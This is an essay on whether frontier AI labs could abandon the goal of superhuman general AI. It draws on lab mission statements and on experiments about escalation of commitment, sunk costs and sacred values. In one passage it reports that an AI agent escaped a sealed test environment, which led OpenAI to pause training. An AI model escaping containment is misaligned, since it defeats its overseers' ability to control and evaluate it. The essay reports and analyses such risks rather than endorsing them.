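# Can frontier AI labs reconsider whether to build superhuman general AI?

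## What the labs have committed to and what reconsidering it would mean

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the world's most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest common meaning is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The heads of all three labs have said publicly that such systems could cause human extinction. The question is whether a lab that set out to build these systems could decide not to if the evidence of danger gets worse, or whether it could only build them more slowly and with better safeguards.

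On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control to build it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want every frontier lab to make the same commitment. In an essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

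Neither company has stopped, and neither announced an intention to stop in these texts. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described models still "growing more powerful by the day". In *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI text that contains the sentence about superintelligence, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. They give human control as the reason both for building and for setting limits. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

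Altman, Brockman and Amodei have each named a circumstance that would end the work. Each can continue without contradicting himself if that circumstance hasn't arisen, but it is hard to work out what would persuade him that it had.

Amodei's sentence gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He attaches a promise only to the last. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, even if the other two reasons still held. That is a strong commitment, but it rests on the company's own beliefs, which depend on who assesses the evidence, what evidence they examine, and how much they stand to lose.

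### The mission statements

One might expect the obstacle to lie in the founding documents. For the most part it doesn't.

Of the labs, OpenAI ties itself most closely to AGI. It states on its *About* page that its mission is to ensure that AGI, meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans", benefits all of humanity. OpenAI plainly takes this to involve building AGI, since the same page continues, "We are building safe and beneficial AGI", though the mission statement alone could be read as not requiring it. OpenAI would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this, and in its 2018 Charter it promised to assist a safety-minded rival that came close first. OpenAI could therefore leave building AGI to someone else and keep its mission, but it is much harder to see how it could do so if nobody built AGI.

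OpenAI still aims to build AGI. In April 2026 it published a new set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) read as a move away from AGI and towards questions of power. The emphasis did shift, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission in its old form and gave the goal as putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. Six weeks later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed three current goals for the company in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). One was an automated AI researcher and another was to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

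Anthropic words its mission differently. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives the mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". A company could in principle work toward that outcome without training the most powerful models, or any models. Anthropic's legal purpose is a little tighter. The company's page *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives it as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. In the incorporation papers that Willison (2026) compared, the 2021 version refers instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", but "advanced AI" appears in both versions. The papers therefore oblige Anthropic to develop advanced AI, but they don't specify how advanced it must be. A company that maintained and improved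 models of today's strength, and went no further, could fairly claim to be doing what they require.

Google DeepMind has the loosest wording of the three: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already fits that description without being a general intelligence. But the lab's ambitions go further than its mission statement. In its account of its own history, Google DeepMind traces its start to 2010 and an approach to "building general AI systems", and it presents AGI as where AI is "ultimately" heading.

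Anthropic and Google DeepMind could give up superhuman general AI without changing the wording of their missions, but OpenAI would have to revise part of its mission. The labs hold to the goal mostly for strategic reasons, since each argues that it can do good only by working at the frontier. OpenAI's Charter says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence, since the worst problems may show up only in models near human level. Anthropic's constitution describes building a potentially dangerous technology as a "calculated bet", made in case powerful AI is "coming regardless". This is a counterfactual argument, which claims that a lab should build AGI because others would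 otherwise build it less safely.

Arguments of this kind treat building as a means. In principle, that leaves the goal more open to reconsideration than a mission would, since people can drop a means that has stopped working. In practice, it may leave the goal less open, because the argument for building depends on what competitors do, and a lab's own safety findings don't change that. If Anthropic learned that its next model was twice as dangerous as it had thought, while rivals were building similar models with less care, the counterfactual argument would be at least as strong as before.

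Definitions of the goal differ, so a company that wanted to stop just short of it would first have to decide which definition to use. OpenAI's *About* page defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, while its Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that was smarter than nearly everyone but still needed a person to set its tasks would meet the first definition but not the second. Outside the three labs, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, defines the next stage, superintelligence, in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as the point where AI exceeds human performance "at all tasks".

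### Pace, conditions and goal

A lab can respond to bad news by changing its pace, its conditions or its goal. The labs often don't distinguish between these in their public statements, which causes much confusion.

A change of pace means pursuing the same goal more slowly or after a pause. OpenAI changed pace in September 2026, when it suspended training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sealed test environment, and then resumed. Such a pause can put a lab at a disadvantage (OpenAI wrote of "a real competitive cost") without changing its goal.

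A change of conditions alters the safeguards or tests that a lab must satisfy before it continues. In the April principles, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other labs to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This raises the requirements for continuing, but OpenAI still plans to continue once it meets them.

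A lab would change its goal by giving up superhuman general AI as its aim, or by aiming at something else. Suleyman suggests one alternative in the text that interest.co.nz carried, where he argues for "domain-specific superintelligence" and against "an unbounded entity with total autonomy". A lab that switched from building a general system to building superhuman tools for medicine or energy would have changed its goal, provided it actually confined each tool to its field. If the medical tool were a general model with a medical label, and the lab kept improving that general model, the lab would have changed only its marketing.

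Conditions and goal are not fully separate, because a condition that nobody can ever meet works as a prohibition. OpenAI's November sentence makes human control such a condition, so if no one can secure it, OpenAI never builds superintelligence. Whether the sentence has any such force depends on details that do not exist yet. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman name no first limit, nobody to check that labs respect it, and no consequence for a lab that doesn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is a question about conditions and not about the goal of exceeding it at all.

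Anthropic came closer to asking that in 2023. *Core views on AI safety* describes a "pessimistic scenario" in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would then be to gather the evidence and warn others. In a slightly less pessimistic version, it would work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic thus described in advance how its own goal might have to change. The document lists the failure of techniques for making AI safer as a sign to watch for, but doesn't specify how much failure would be conclusive.

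### What counts as genuine reconsideration

The labs' continued work on superhuman general AI doesn't show whether they have reconsidered building it. An organisation can discuss its purpose every week without ever reconsidering it, or reconsider it honestly and decide to carry on. Three questions help to tell these cases apart.

Evidence plays a part in an organisation's decision to continue only if a different finding could have led it to stop. The clearest way to show this is a stopping condition, which is a finding, written down in advance, that obliges the organisation to stop. Amodei's "we would stop" has the form of a stopping condition but doesn't specify the finding.

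Whether a lab has reconsidered depends partly on whether someone with the power to stop asked the question, and when. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. That is evidence of doubt inside the companies, but those employees cannot halt a training run. Anthropic's board could, and stockholders and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect that board. At OpenAI, the non-profit Foundation governs the business. Amodei recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" from the years before Anthropic existed. He answered it partly by deciding that how people build AI matters as well as whether they do. That decision, based on the evidence of the time, does not show that he has reconsidered the question in light of 2026's models.

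Money, contracts, or a belief that stopping would achieve nothing can keep it from being a real option. Amodei's "infeasible" applies to stopping AI development as a whole. A single company may be able to stop even if the world can't, and the bracketed promise assumes that Anthropic can. The counterfactual argument then returns in another form, which is that one company could stop, but there would be no point because others would carry on. That may be a good argument, but if the people in charge accept it before they open a risk report, the report can't lead them to stop.

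Suppose a lab's committee reviews 20 risk reports over several years, one for each new model, and approves all 20. Critics call it a rubber stamp. The lab replies that it builds its models carefully and that the committee found this to be so.

The record can't settle this, and a little arithmetic shows why. A closed committee, one that would approve anything, produces 20 approvals out of 20 with certainty. An open committee, one that really would refuse a bad report, approves each report with some probability *p*, which depends on how often the lab's work deserves approval. If the reports are independent of one another, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is *p* multiplied by itself 20 times. For an observer who began by thinking the two kinds of committee equally likely:

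| Chance that an open committee approves any one report | Chance that it approves all 20 | Observer's probability, after 20 approvals, that the committee is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 90% | 12% | 89% |
| 80% | 1% | 99% |

Two readers can reason correctly from the same 20 approvals and reach different conclusions because they disagree about how many refusals there should have been, and the approvals contain no information about that. A reader who trusts the lab's engineering starts in the top row and learns almost nothing from the record, while one who thinks one report in five ought to fail starts in the bottom row and ends up nearly certain that the review is a rubber stamp.

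An open committee can also be sincerely wrong. *Core views on AI safety* warns that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If that is right, we would expect 20 honest reviews to find 20 well-behaved models in either scenario, until a model is powerful enough to reveal the difference.

Other facts would help far more than a twenty-first approval. One is whether the committee wrote down its criteria for refusal before it saw any results, and whether anyone changed them when a model came close to meeting them. Another is whether the lab withdrew or rebuilt any projects because their teams expected a refusal. That would count in the committee's favour, but the tally of approvals would not show it. Someone could also test the committee by giving it an invented report with a damning result, much as airports send dummy weapons past their own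 screeners. It would also help to know whether the committee could halt a project or only advise, whether the lab had already promised the model to customers, and how much of the members' own wealth depended on approval.

Even a committee that passed all of these checks might never have considered whether the lab should be trying to build superhuman general AI. Each of its 20 reports was about whether a particular model was safe enough to go ahead. If the committee had refused three of the models, the lab would have fixed them and tried again, which would have changed only the pace or conditions of development. Whether to pursue the goal at all is a separate question, and someone with the power to act on the answer would have to put it on the agenda.

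## Experiments on persisting with failing projects

Altman, Brockman and Amodei all helped to found the companies they run. If new evidence makes building superhuman AI look worse, the people judging that evidence will include those who chose to build it. Psychologists have studied this kind of situation since the 1970s. They call it escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. The research is less solid than its reputation, but some findings have held up when retested, and these are more relevant to the labs than the famous result.

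### Staw's experiment

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the study that started the field. He asked 240 business students at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company with a consumer products division and an industrial products division.

Some of the students first decided which division should get $10 million. They then saw figures for the next five years. In one version, the division they had picked returned to profit while the other kept declining, and in the second version the reverse happened. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. The remaining students made only this last decision. They learned that another financial officer had made the first one, so they were not to blame for its results.

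Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million a student gave to the division that had received the original $10 million. Students who had chosen a division and then watched it fail gave it an average of about $13 million. In each of the other three conditions, the average was between $8 million and $10 million.

He explained this as self-justification. People who are responsible for a failure want to keep believing that they decided sensibly. Withdrawing the money would mean admitting that they didn't, while investing more leaves a chance that the choice will turn out well. On this account, escalation requires both personal responsibility and a bad result.

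### What happened when others repeated it

Nobody published a close replication for more than four decades. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, then reported one that used Staw's materials, with a plan that they had registered in advance and 400 adults whom they had recruited online. They describe the outcome as partial support. The averages show which part:

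| Condition | Staw, 240 students (rounded) | Dhanda and colleagues, 400 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first choice, results bad | $13m | $8.4m |
| Made the first choice, results good | $9m | $11.5m |
| Inherited the first choice, results bad | $9m | $7.0m |
| Inherited the first choice, results good | $8m | $9.0m |

In both studies, people gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves. But failure made them give more in Staw's study and less in the replication. There, participants who had backed a failing division gave it an average of $8.4 million of the $20 million in new money and gave the rest to its rival, which is roughly what a sensible investor would do.

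The replication is also evidence against the self-justification account. The gap between people who chose and people who inherited the choice was $1.4 million after bad results and $2.5 million after good ones. If people were mainly excusing a mistake, the gap should have been larger after bad results, because someone whose choice has succeeded has nothing to excuse.

A simpler explanation is that people who choose a division usually do so because they prefer it, while people who inherit a choice have no such preference on average. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) cites earlier work by Schulz-Hardt which found that responsibility can increase reinvestment simply through preference. A founder who keeps funding a project may be defending a past decision or may still believe the reasons for it, and the two look the same from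 the outside.

Other attempts to replicate Staw's finding have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) reports no escalation among 365 participants, who "simply invested more in more promising projects". In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), Singer and Singer made people responsible for a choice that had failed, Staw's crucial condition, and also found no escalation. Participants who tend to dwell on threats cut the failing division's money, while those who tend to push threats out of mind ignored the bad figures and split the money about evenly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one further attempt, from 2022, with mixed results.

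Economists have found a little more support for the idea. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. They found that people did react differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results each contribute to escalation, but that it can occur without them.

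The best-known summary of the field, *Cleaning up the big muddy* (2012) by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, came before most of these retests. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, and it found several distinct causes of escalation, including concern for reputation. It also criticized researchers for concentrating on projects and individual psychology "at the expense of social and structural factors", which are the factors one would most want to know about in a company. A meta-analysis can only include studies that can be found, so its averages will be too high if researchers in earlier decades left failed experiments unpublished. The failed retests are a reason to suspect that they did.

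I would therefore not rely on the claim that bad news makes people invest more. The claim that people favour a course because they chose it is better supported.

### Money already spent

Escalation is closely related to the sunk cost effect, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. People cannot recover a sunk cost whatever they decide next, so it is no reason to prefer one option to another.

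In a classic experiment from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the funds to finish. Another 60 students read nearly the same story, in which the plane's prospects were equally poor but the company hadn't started the project. Only 10 of them would have spent the money.

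In another version, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the chance that the plane would be a financial success. Those who had already spent the money put it at 41 out of 100 on average, and those who hadn't put it at 34. The students who had spent the money were therefore more optimistic, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the decision to continue or followed from it.

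They also tested this with real money, by randomly charging the first 60 buyers of season tickets at a university theatre either the full price of $15 or $2 or $7 less. Over the first half of the season, the full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets each and the discounted buyers about 3.3. In the second half the difference disappeared. Each group had fewer than 20 people, but a later study supports their finding. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for one that was clearly better. About 23% refused, and people's general tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of those refusals.

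Prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, offers one explanation for why money already spent affects people's decisions. It holds that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose someone has a ticket to a football game on the night of a blizzard, and the pleasure of the game would exactly cancel the misery of the journey. If the ticket was free, they don't mind whether they go. If they paid $12 for it, they have already taken a loss, and the misery of the journey feels smaller added to that loss than it would on its own. The pleasure of the game is unchanged, so they go. For the same reason, people who are losing take gambles that they would have refused at the start.

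An industry can exploit this tendency. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time they objected, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody would stop construction.

### How responsible people read the evidence

In experiments at the University of Göttingen, Schultze and colleagues tested whether people avoid unwelcome information and did not find that they do. This bears on whether lab leaders who really want to know if their project is too dangerous would still avoid such information.

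A 1987 study had convinced many researchers that people responsible for a failing investment look for information that supports it. Schultze and colleagues repeated that study with many more participants, then twice more with better methods. They found that responsible participants were no more likely than the others to look for supporting information.

The bias appeared later, when participants judged the information. In two of the experiments, only participants who had made the failing investment judged the information in a way that favoured reinvesting. This bias partly explained why they put in more money than the other participants. It appeared whether participants had chosen the information themselves or the experimenters had given it to them.

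Schultze and colleagues have a good explanation for why the two differ. We can check whether we have searched fairly by comparing how much we read from each side. It is much harder to check whether we have weighed the evidence fairly. A report that contradicts our beliefs grabs our attention, so we read it closely and find flaws. We are less critical of a report that agrees with us. This can happen without our noticing, even when we sincerely want to be objective.

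Small differences of this kind add up. Imagine two people who both start with a 1% estimate that a planned AI system would escape human control. Ten independent warnings then arrive over several years. The first person judges that each warning doubles the odds. The second reads the same warnings, finds a few more weaknesses in each, and judges that each raises the odds by a fifth. At the end the first person puts the danger at 91% and the second at 6%. The second person never hid from a report or dismissed one outright, and moved in the right direction every time. (The numbers are invented, and the bias in the experiments need not be anything like so large.)

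More testing is therefore only a partial remedy for a lab. A company can improve its search for evidence by commissioning outside evaluations, publishing very long risk reports and rewarding staff for finding problems. But if the people who chose the goal also decide how much each finding matters, these measures don't change the step where Schultze and colleagues found the bias, which is weighing the evidence.

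### Identity and reputation

A finding that nobody should build AGI would reflect badly on what a lab's founders have done with their working lives. Joel Brockner and colleagues examined this kind of threat in a 1986 paper on feedback "having negative implications for self-identity", and researchers have since treated such threats as a separate possible influence on whether people persist with failing projects.

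Newer research concerns where a goal comes from. In the first experiment in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, people who had set a goal for themselves put more time into their original course than people who had inherited the goal. The proposed reason is that people try harder to reach goals they have set, and they can do so without trying to excuse a past decision. If that holds in companies, a founder should find it harder than a hired successor to drop the founding aim, and founders still run several frontier labs.

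Other people's opinions matter too. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments on how observers regard someone who persists. The researchers recruited 3,888 people and analysed responses from about 2,600, after removing those who failed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive in much the same position as the one with the radar-proof plane. Some read that the executive finished the inferior product, and others that the executive cut the company's losses. Participants rated the executive who carried on higher on integrity and goodwill, while the ratings for ability differed less. So they saw finishing more as a sign of someone who keeps their word than as a clever decision.

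In the second experiment, each participant received a small sum and could pass any of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount passed on, and the partner could return some. Participants who believed that their partner had carried on with the failing project passed on 60% of their money, and those who believed that the partner had stopped passed on 47%. Dorison and colleagues report this as 29% more money for partners who had carried on.

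In the third experiment, participants took the partner's role, and the results gave the observers' judgment some support. People who chose to persist returned 35% of the money, against 31% for people who chose to stop. This small difference suggests that persistence is some evidence of character. Participants were also no more likely to persist when they knew that someone was watching. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so well that they follow them even in private. If so, meeting in private wouldn't by itself let a lab discuss its goal more freely.

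A lab depends on trust from investors, staff and customers, many of whom signed up for AGI. Given these results, we expect some of them would trust its leaders less if they gave it up, even for good reasons. But observers seem to reward consistency between words and deeds, which could also favor a leader who stops. Amodei has already promised to stop if he loses faith in safe AI, so he would be keeping his word by stopping in that case. Nobody has tested whether observers reward a leader for stopping as promised, but a stopping condition that everyone knows about should at least reduce the loss of trust.

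### Action and inaction

Wording also affects whether people persist. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) gave participants another version of the radar story, in which half of a $10 million budget had been spent and a better product was already on sale elsewhere. The choice was the same in substance, but one group read that the project would close unless they acted to authorise more money, and another read that it would continue unless they acted to stop it.

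People were more willing to continue when continuing, rather than stopping, required action. On a scale from 0 to 100, their willingness was 57 versus 40 in the first experiment, and the gap was about 9 to 11 points in the other three. Across all four experiments, with 776 participants, the effect size was *d* = 0.37. This means the two groups differed by 0.37 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), which is conventionally considered between small and medium. All four experiments used the same story, and Feldman and Wong warn against drawing strong conclusions before other researchers try different ones.

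The direction may surprise anyone who expects people to stick with the default. Feldman and Wong's explanation is that people prefer to leave things alone when they are going well, but after a setback they feel they should do something, so they lean towards whichever option looks like action.

In the labs' counterfactual argument, building looks like the active option, and leaving looks like standing aside while others carry on. If the finding applies here, a frightening safety report could strengthen the urge to build, because building seems to be what a concerned person can do. A lab could instead warn others and work to halt AI progress, the tasks Anthropic set out for its pessimistic scenarios in 2023. A board that had these options in writing would be choosing between two kinds of action.

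### Is AGI a failing project?

According to Dhanda and colleagues, a situation is one of escalation when someone has invested in reaching a goal, learns that the investment isn't reaching it, and can either continue or withdraw. The labs have invested and can withdraw, but AGI development isn't failing by its own measure. The models keep getting more capable, and customers pay for them. The reason to reconsider is that success might kill a great many people who had no part in the decision.

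To reproduce the labs' situation, Staw would have had to tell the students that their division of the fictional company was making record profits and that its factory might be poisoning the town's water supply. None of the experiments described here did that, so how far they apply to the labs depends on which of their findings require a failing project.

Prospect theory can explain persistence only when people are losing, because it predicts that losses make them more willing to gamble. A growing lab isn't losing, and the theory predicts that people who are ahead will protect what they have. But if a lab's leaders measure themselves against a rival, a pause may feel to them like a certain loss, and continuing like a gamble that might avoid it. OpenAI's remark about the competitive disadvantage of its September pause suggests that its leaders see pausing at least partly this way.

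Findings about sunk costs apply in part to AI labs. Labs and their backers have spent enormous sums on data centres, but much of that money isn't sunk, because a company that gave up on superhuman AI could still use its chips to run its existing models or sell the capacity. Nobody could recover the money spent on training runs and research that only make sense as steps toward something more powerful, or the years people have given to that work.

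Of the experimental findings, biased weighing of evidence applies best to AI labs, because it requires only that people prefer one conclusion, whether the unwelcome report is about lost profits or loss of control over AI. The replication of Staw's study also suggests that labs would favor their earlier choice. Their position most resembles that of participants who had made the first choice and seen it do well. Those participants committed the most money, $11.5 million, and the advantage people gave their own choice was also largest when it had done well.

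Success also removes a reason to stop. In the newer experiments, people mostly behaved sensibly because they saw the figures get worse and moved their money. A lab's accounts contain no such warning, since the possible harm falls on other people and lies in the future. Revenue would look the same in the year before a catastrophe as it would if none were coming. The more reassuring results, such as those of Białek and colleagues, are therefore only mildly reassuring about the labs. They show that people respond to feedback about whether a project is succeeding, and for the labs that feedback favours carrying on.

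These experiments have two general limitations. First, most participants made one imaginary decision in a few minutes, and *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested the effect of responsibility with real consequences. Lab leaders have far more at stake, which could make them more defensive or more careful, and they have boards and colleagues to argue with. Second, the experiments measure averages, so they can't show that any particular founder is biased.

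A more basic objection is that persistence is often right. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that in a typical escalation experiment nobody can say what the correct investment would be, which is why researchers compare people responsible for the first decision with people who had no part in it. That comparison can reveal a difference between the groups, but not which group is closer to the correct investment. Someone who has worked on a project for ten years may persist because they understand it better than a newcomer does. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that people can persist with a hopeless project for too long or abandon a good one too early. A lab that gave up whenever a test went badly would make the second mistake, and if AI could be made safe, the loss to medicine alone might be very large.

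I think this objection defeats the claim that the labs' persistence proves they are irrational. It does less to show that we can trust their judgement, because a person can be right to continue and still give the contrary evidence too little weight. It also matters whether stopping too early or continuing too long is easier to undo. In Staw's company both mistakes cost money, and the company survives either way. A lab that stopped too early could in principle start again, but it could not take back something uncontrollable once it had built it. The labs answer that stopping alone is also hard to undo, because a less careful rival might have built superhuman AI by the time they started again. Whether they are right depends on what the rivals would do, and we can't learn that from experiments on how people treat their own past decisions.

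## Experiments on values people refuse to trade

People hold some commitments that they think it is wrong to weigh against anything else. This differs from escalation of commitment, in which people weigh evidence but do it badly. A mother offered $5 million for her child, for example, would refuse any amount. If some people in frontier labs feel that way about AGI, paying them to stop might only make them more determined to build it.

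Psychologists call the object of such a commitment a sacred value. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a value that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. It need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and individual liberty. A routine trade-off, such as paying a cleaner, involves only ordinary values. A taboo trade-off, such as selling a vote, exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one. A tragic trade-off, such as deciding which of two dying patients gets the only liver, is a choice between two sacred values.

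The definition concerns what people profess, and they may act otherwise. Parents who call their children's safety priceless still drive them to the beach.

### Outrage at thinking too long

In the first of five experiments, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarian to Marxist, to judge two kinds of trade. Five were routine, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine were trades the researchers expected most Americans to find taboo, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. The students rated how angry and upset each trade made them, and how cruel, irrational or crazy they thought anyone who would allow it. The researchers combined these and similar answers into a seven-point measure of moral outrage, which averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. The taboo trades hardly bothered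 the libertarians, while the Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones. Groups differ in what they hold sacred, so people inside a company could treat a goal as sacred even if outsiders do not.

The researchers also measured moral cleansing, their term for acts that reaffirm a value after something has threatened it. They described a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights and asked students how willing they would be to volunteer against it. Half answered before seeing the list of trades and half afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 out of 7 in the first group and about 5.6 in the second, even though the second group had only thought about the trades and hadn't made any.

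In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the $1 million on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In another he had one liver and two dying boys. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he needed much time and thought. Their average outrage at him, again out of 7, was as follows:

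| Robert's choice | Quick and easy decision | Slow and difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| A boy's life or money (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One boy's life or another's (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look worse when money was involved and better when it wasn't. Choosing Johnny over the money only partly protected him. Outrage was 1.51 when he made that choice at once and about 3.4 when he made it after long thought. People who read about a slow decision between life and money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the close call worried readers, because the next decision might go the other way. They also acknowledge that the story may simply have drawn attention to a need for more medical resources.

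If people at a lab held AGI sacred, a director who spent three months considering whether to abandon it for commercial reasons would lose her colleagues' trust, even if she then voted to carry on. Her colleagues would probably respect her for deliberating that long if they saw the decision as a conflict between two sacred values, AGI and human survival.

The other experiments concerned evidence and ideas that people think it wrong to use. In the third, 199 students judged an insurance executive who could charge more in towns with more fires and break-ins, or refuse to sell there. When told that the high-risk towns were mostly Black, racially liberal students most strongly supported charging everyone the same. They were no more likely than other students to dispute the figures, but they objected to the company using them, even if they were true and using them made more money. In the fourth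 experiment, 330 people set a premium themselves. When they learned that the high-risk neighbourhoods were largely Black, liberals cut their price by an average of $190 and the rest by $22. Many readers will think the liberals were right, and the experiment doesn't show that they were wrong.

The fifth experiment asked 225 students to consider how the life of Jesus might have gone differently, for instance if Joseph had not believed the angel's message about Mary. Christian fundamentalists rejected these suggestions far more firmly than others did and reported more outrage. One explained that God would not have left the success of Jesus's mission to chance. The fundamentalists accepted the same kind of reasoning about ordinary families and betrayals.

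### How a taboo trade becomes acceptable

People defend sacred values fiercely, but often only briefly. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), a review of the research, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

Most people dislike the idea of selling organs, for example, but Tetlock found that they softened when he could convince them that sales would save patients who would otherwise die, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation. The choice was then between two sacred values, the taboo on selling the body and a patient's life. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a less dramatic method, which is to make the trade sound routine by talking vaguely of "costs and benefits" and "analysis" without mentioning the sacred value or the money.

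The method has limits. In *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) studied people's reactions to churches that used commercial marketing and drug companies that priced medicines by their worth to patients. Appeals to the good of the community reduced people's distress, especially when they paid little attention to the organisation's motives. When people were alert to an attempt at persuasion, these appeals worked less well and openly commercial justifications worked better.

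### Iran's nuclear programme

People have refused to sell votes and children for a long time, but the oldest of the three leading labs was founded in 2010. A closer comparison for AGI is a technology that people came to treat as sacred within a few years, as may have happened with Iran's nuclear programme.

In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked 75 Iranians, online and in English, how they felt about Iran stopping its nuclear programme. Some 23% said Iran definitely needed to stop, 15% did not object, and 52% would accept stopping if the benefits were great enough. The other eight people (11%) said Iran shouldn't stop however great the benefits, and the researchers classed them as holding the programme sacred.

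Each participant then considered a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would drastically reduce its military aid to Israel. For half of them, the deal also included $40 billion for Iran from the European Union. Because the subject was politically sensitive, the researchers asked participants to predict how the Iranian public would react rather than give their own opinions. The money made no difference to most people's predictions, but those who held the programme sacred predicted less approval and much more anger when the deal included the money.

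Eight people divided between two deals are very weak evidence. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledged the small number in a footnote, but argued that the result was plausible because it matched earlier research. In *Iranian Nukes* (2010), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asked whether the researchers were "overplaying the views of a fringe population" and pointed out that they had not asked separately about nuclear weapons. If only peaceful nuclear energy was sacred, material incentives might still persuade Iranians to give up the idea of a bomb.

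In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) followed with a much larger survey, this time in Farsi. They asked 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Again, only a small share treated the issue as sacred, at 14% for energy and 13% for weapons. Participants read about a new deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes. Some read only this, while others also read either that Iran would receive $40 billion or that it would face more sanctions if it refused. Participants then rated how much they approved of the deal and predicted how angry it would make the Iranian people.

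Among participants who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either the money or the threat lowered approval and raised predicted anger, and the two effects did not differ significantly. Other participants' answers hardly changed. For nuclear weapons, neither addition had a detectable effect on either group.

These results don't establish that Iranians felt differently about energy and weapons, because the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Only 75 people held weapons sacred, so the survey could easily have missed an effect among them. The fall in approval for the energy deal was only just statistically significant, and only on the more lenient version of the test.

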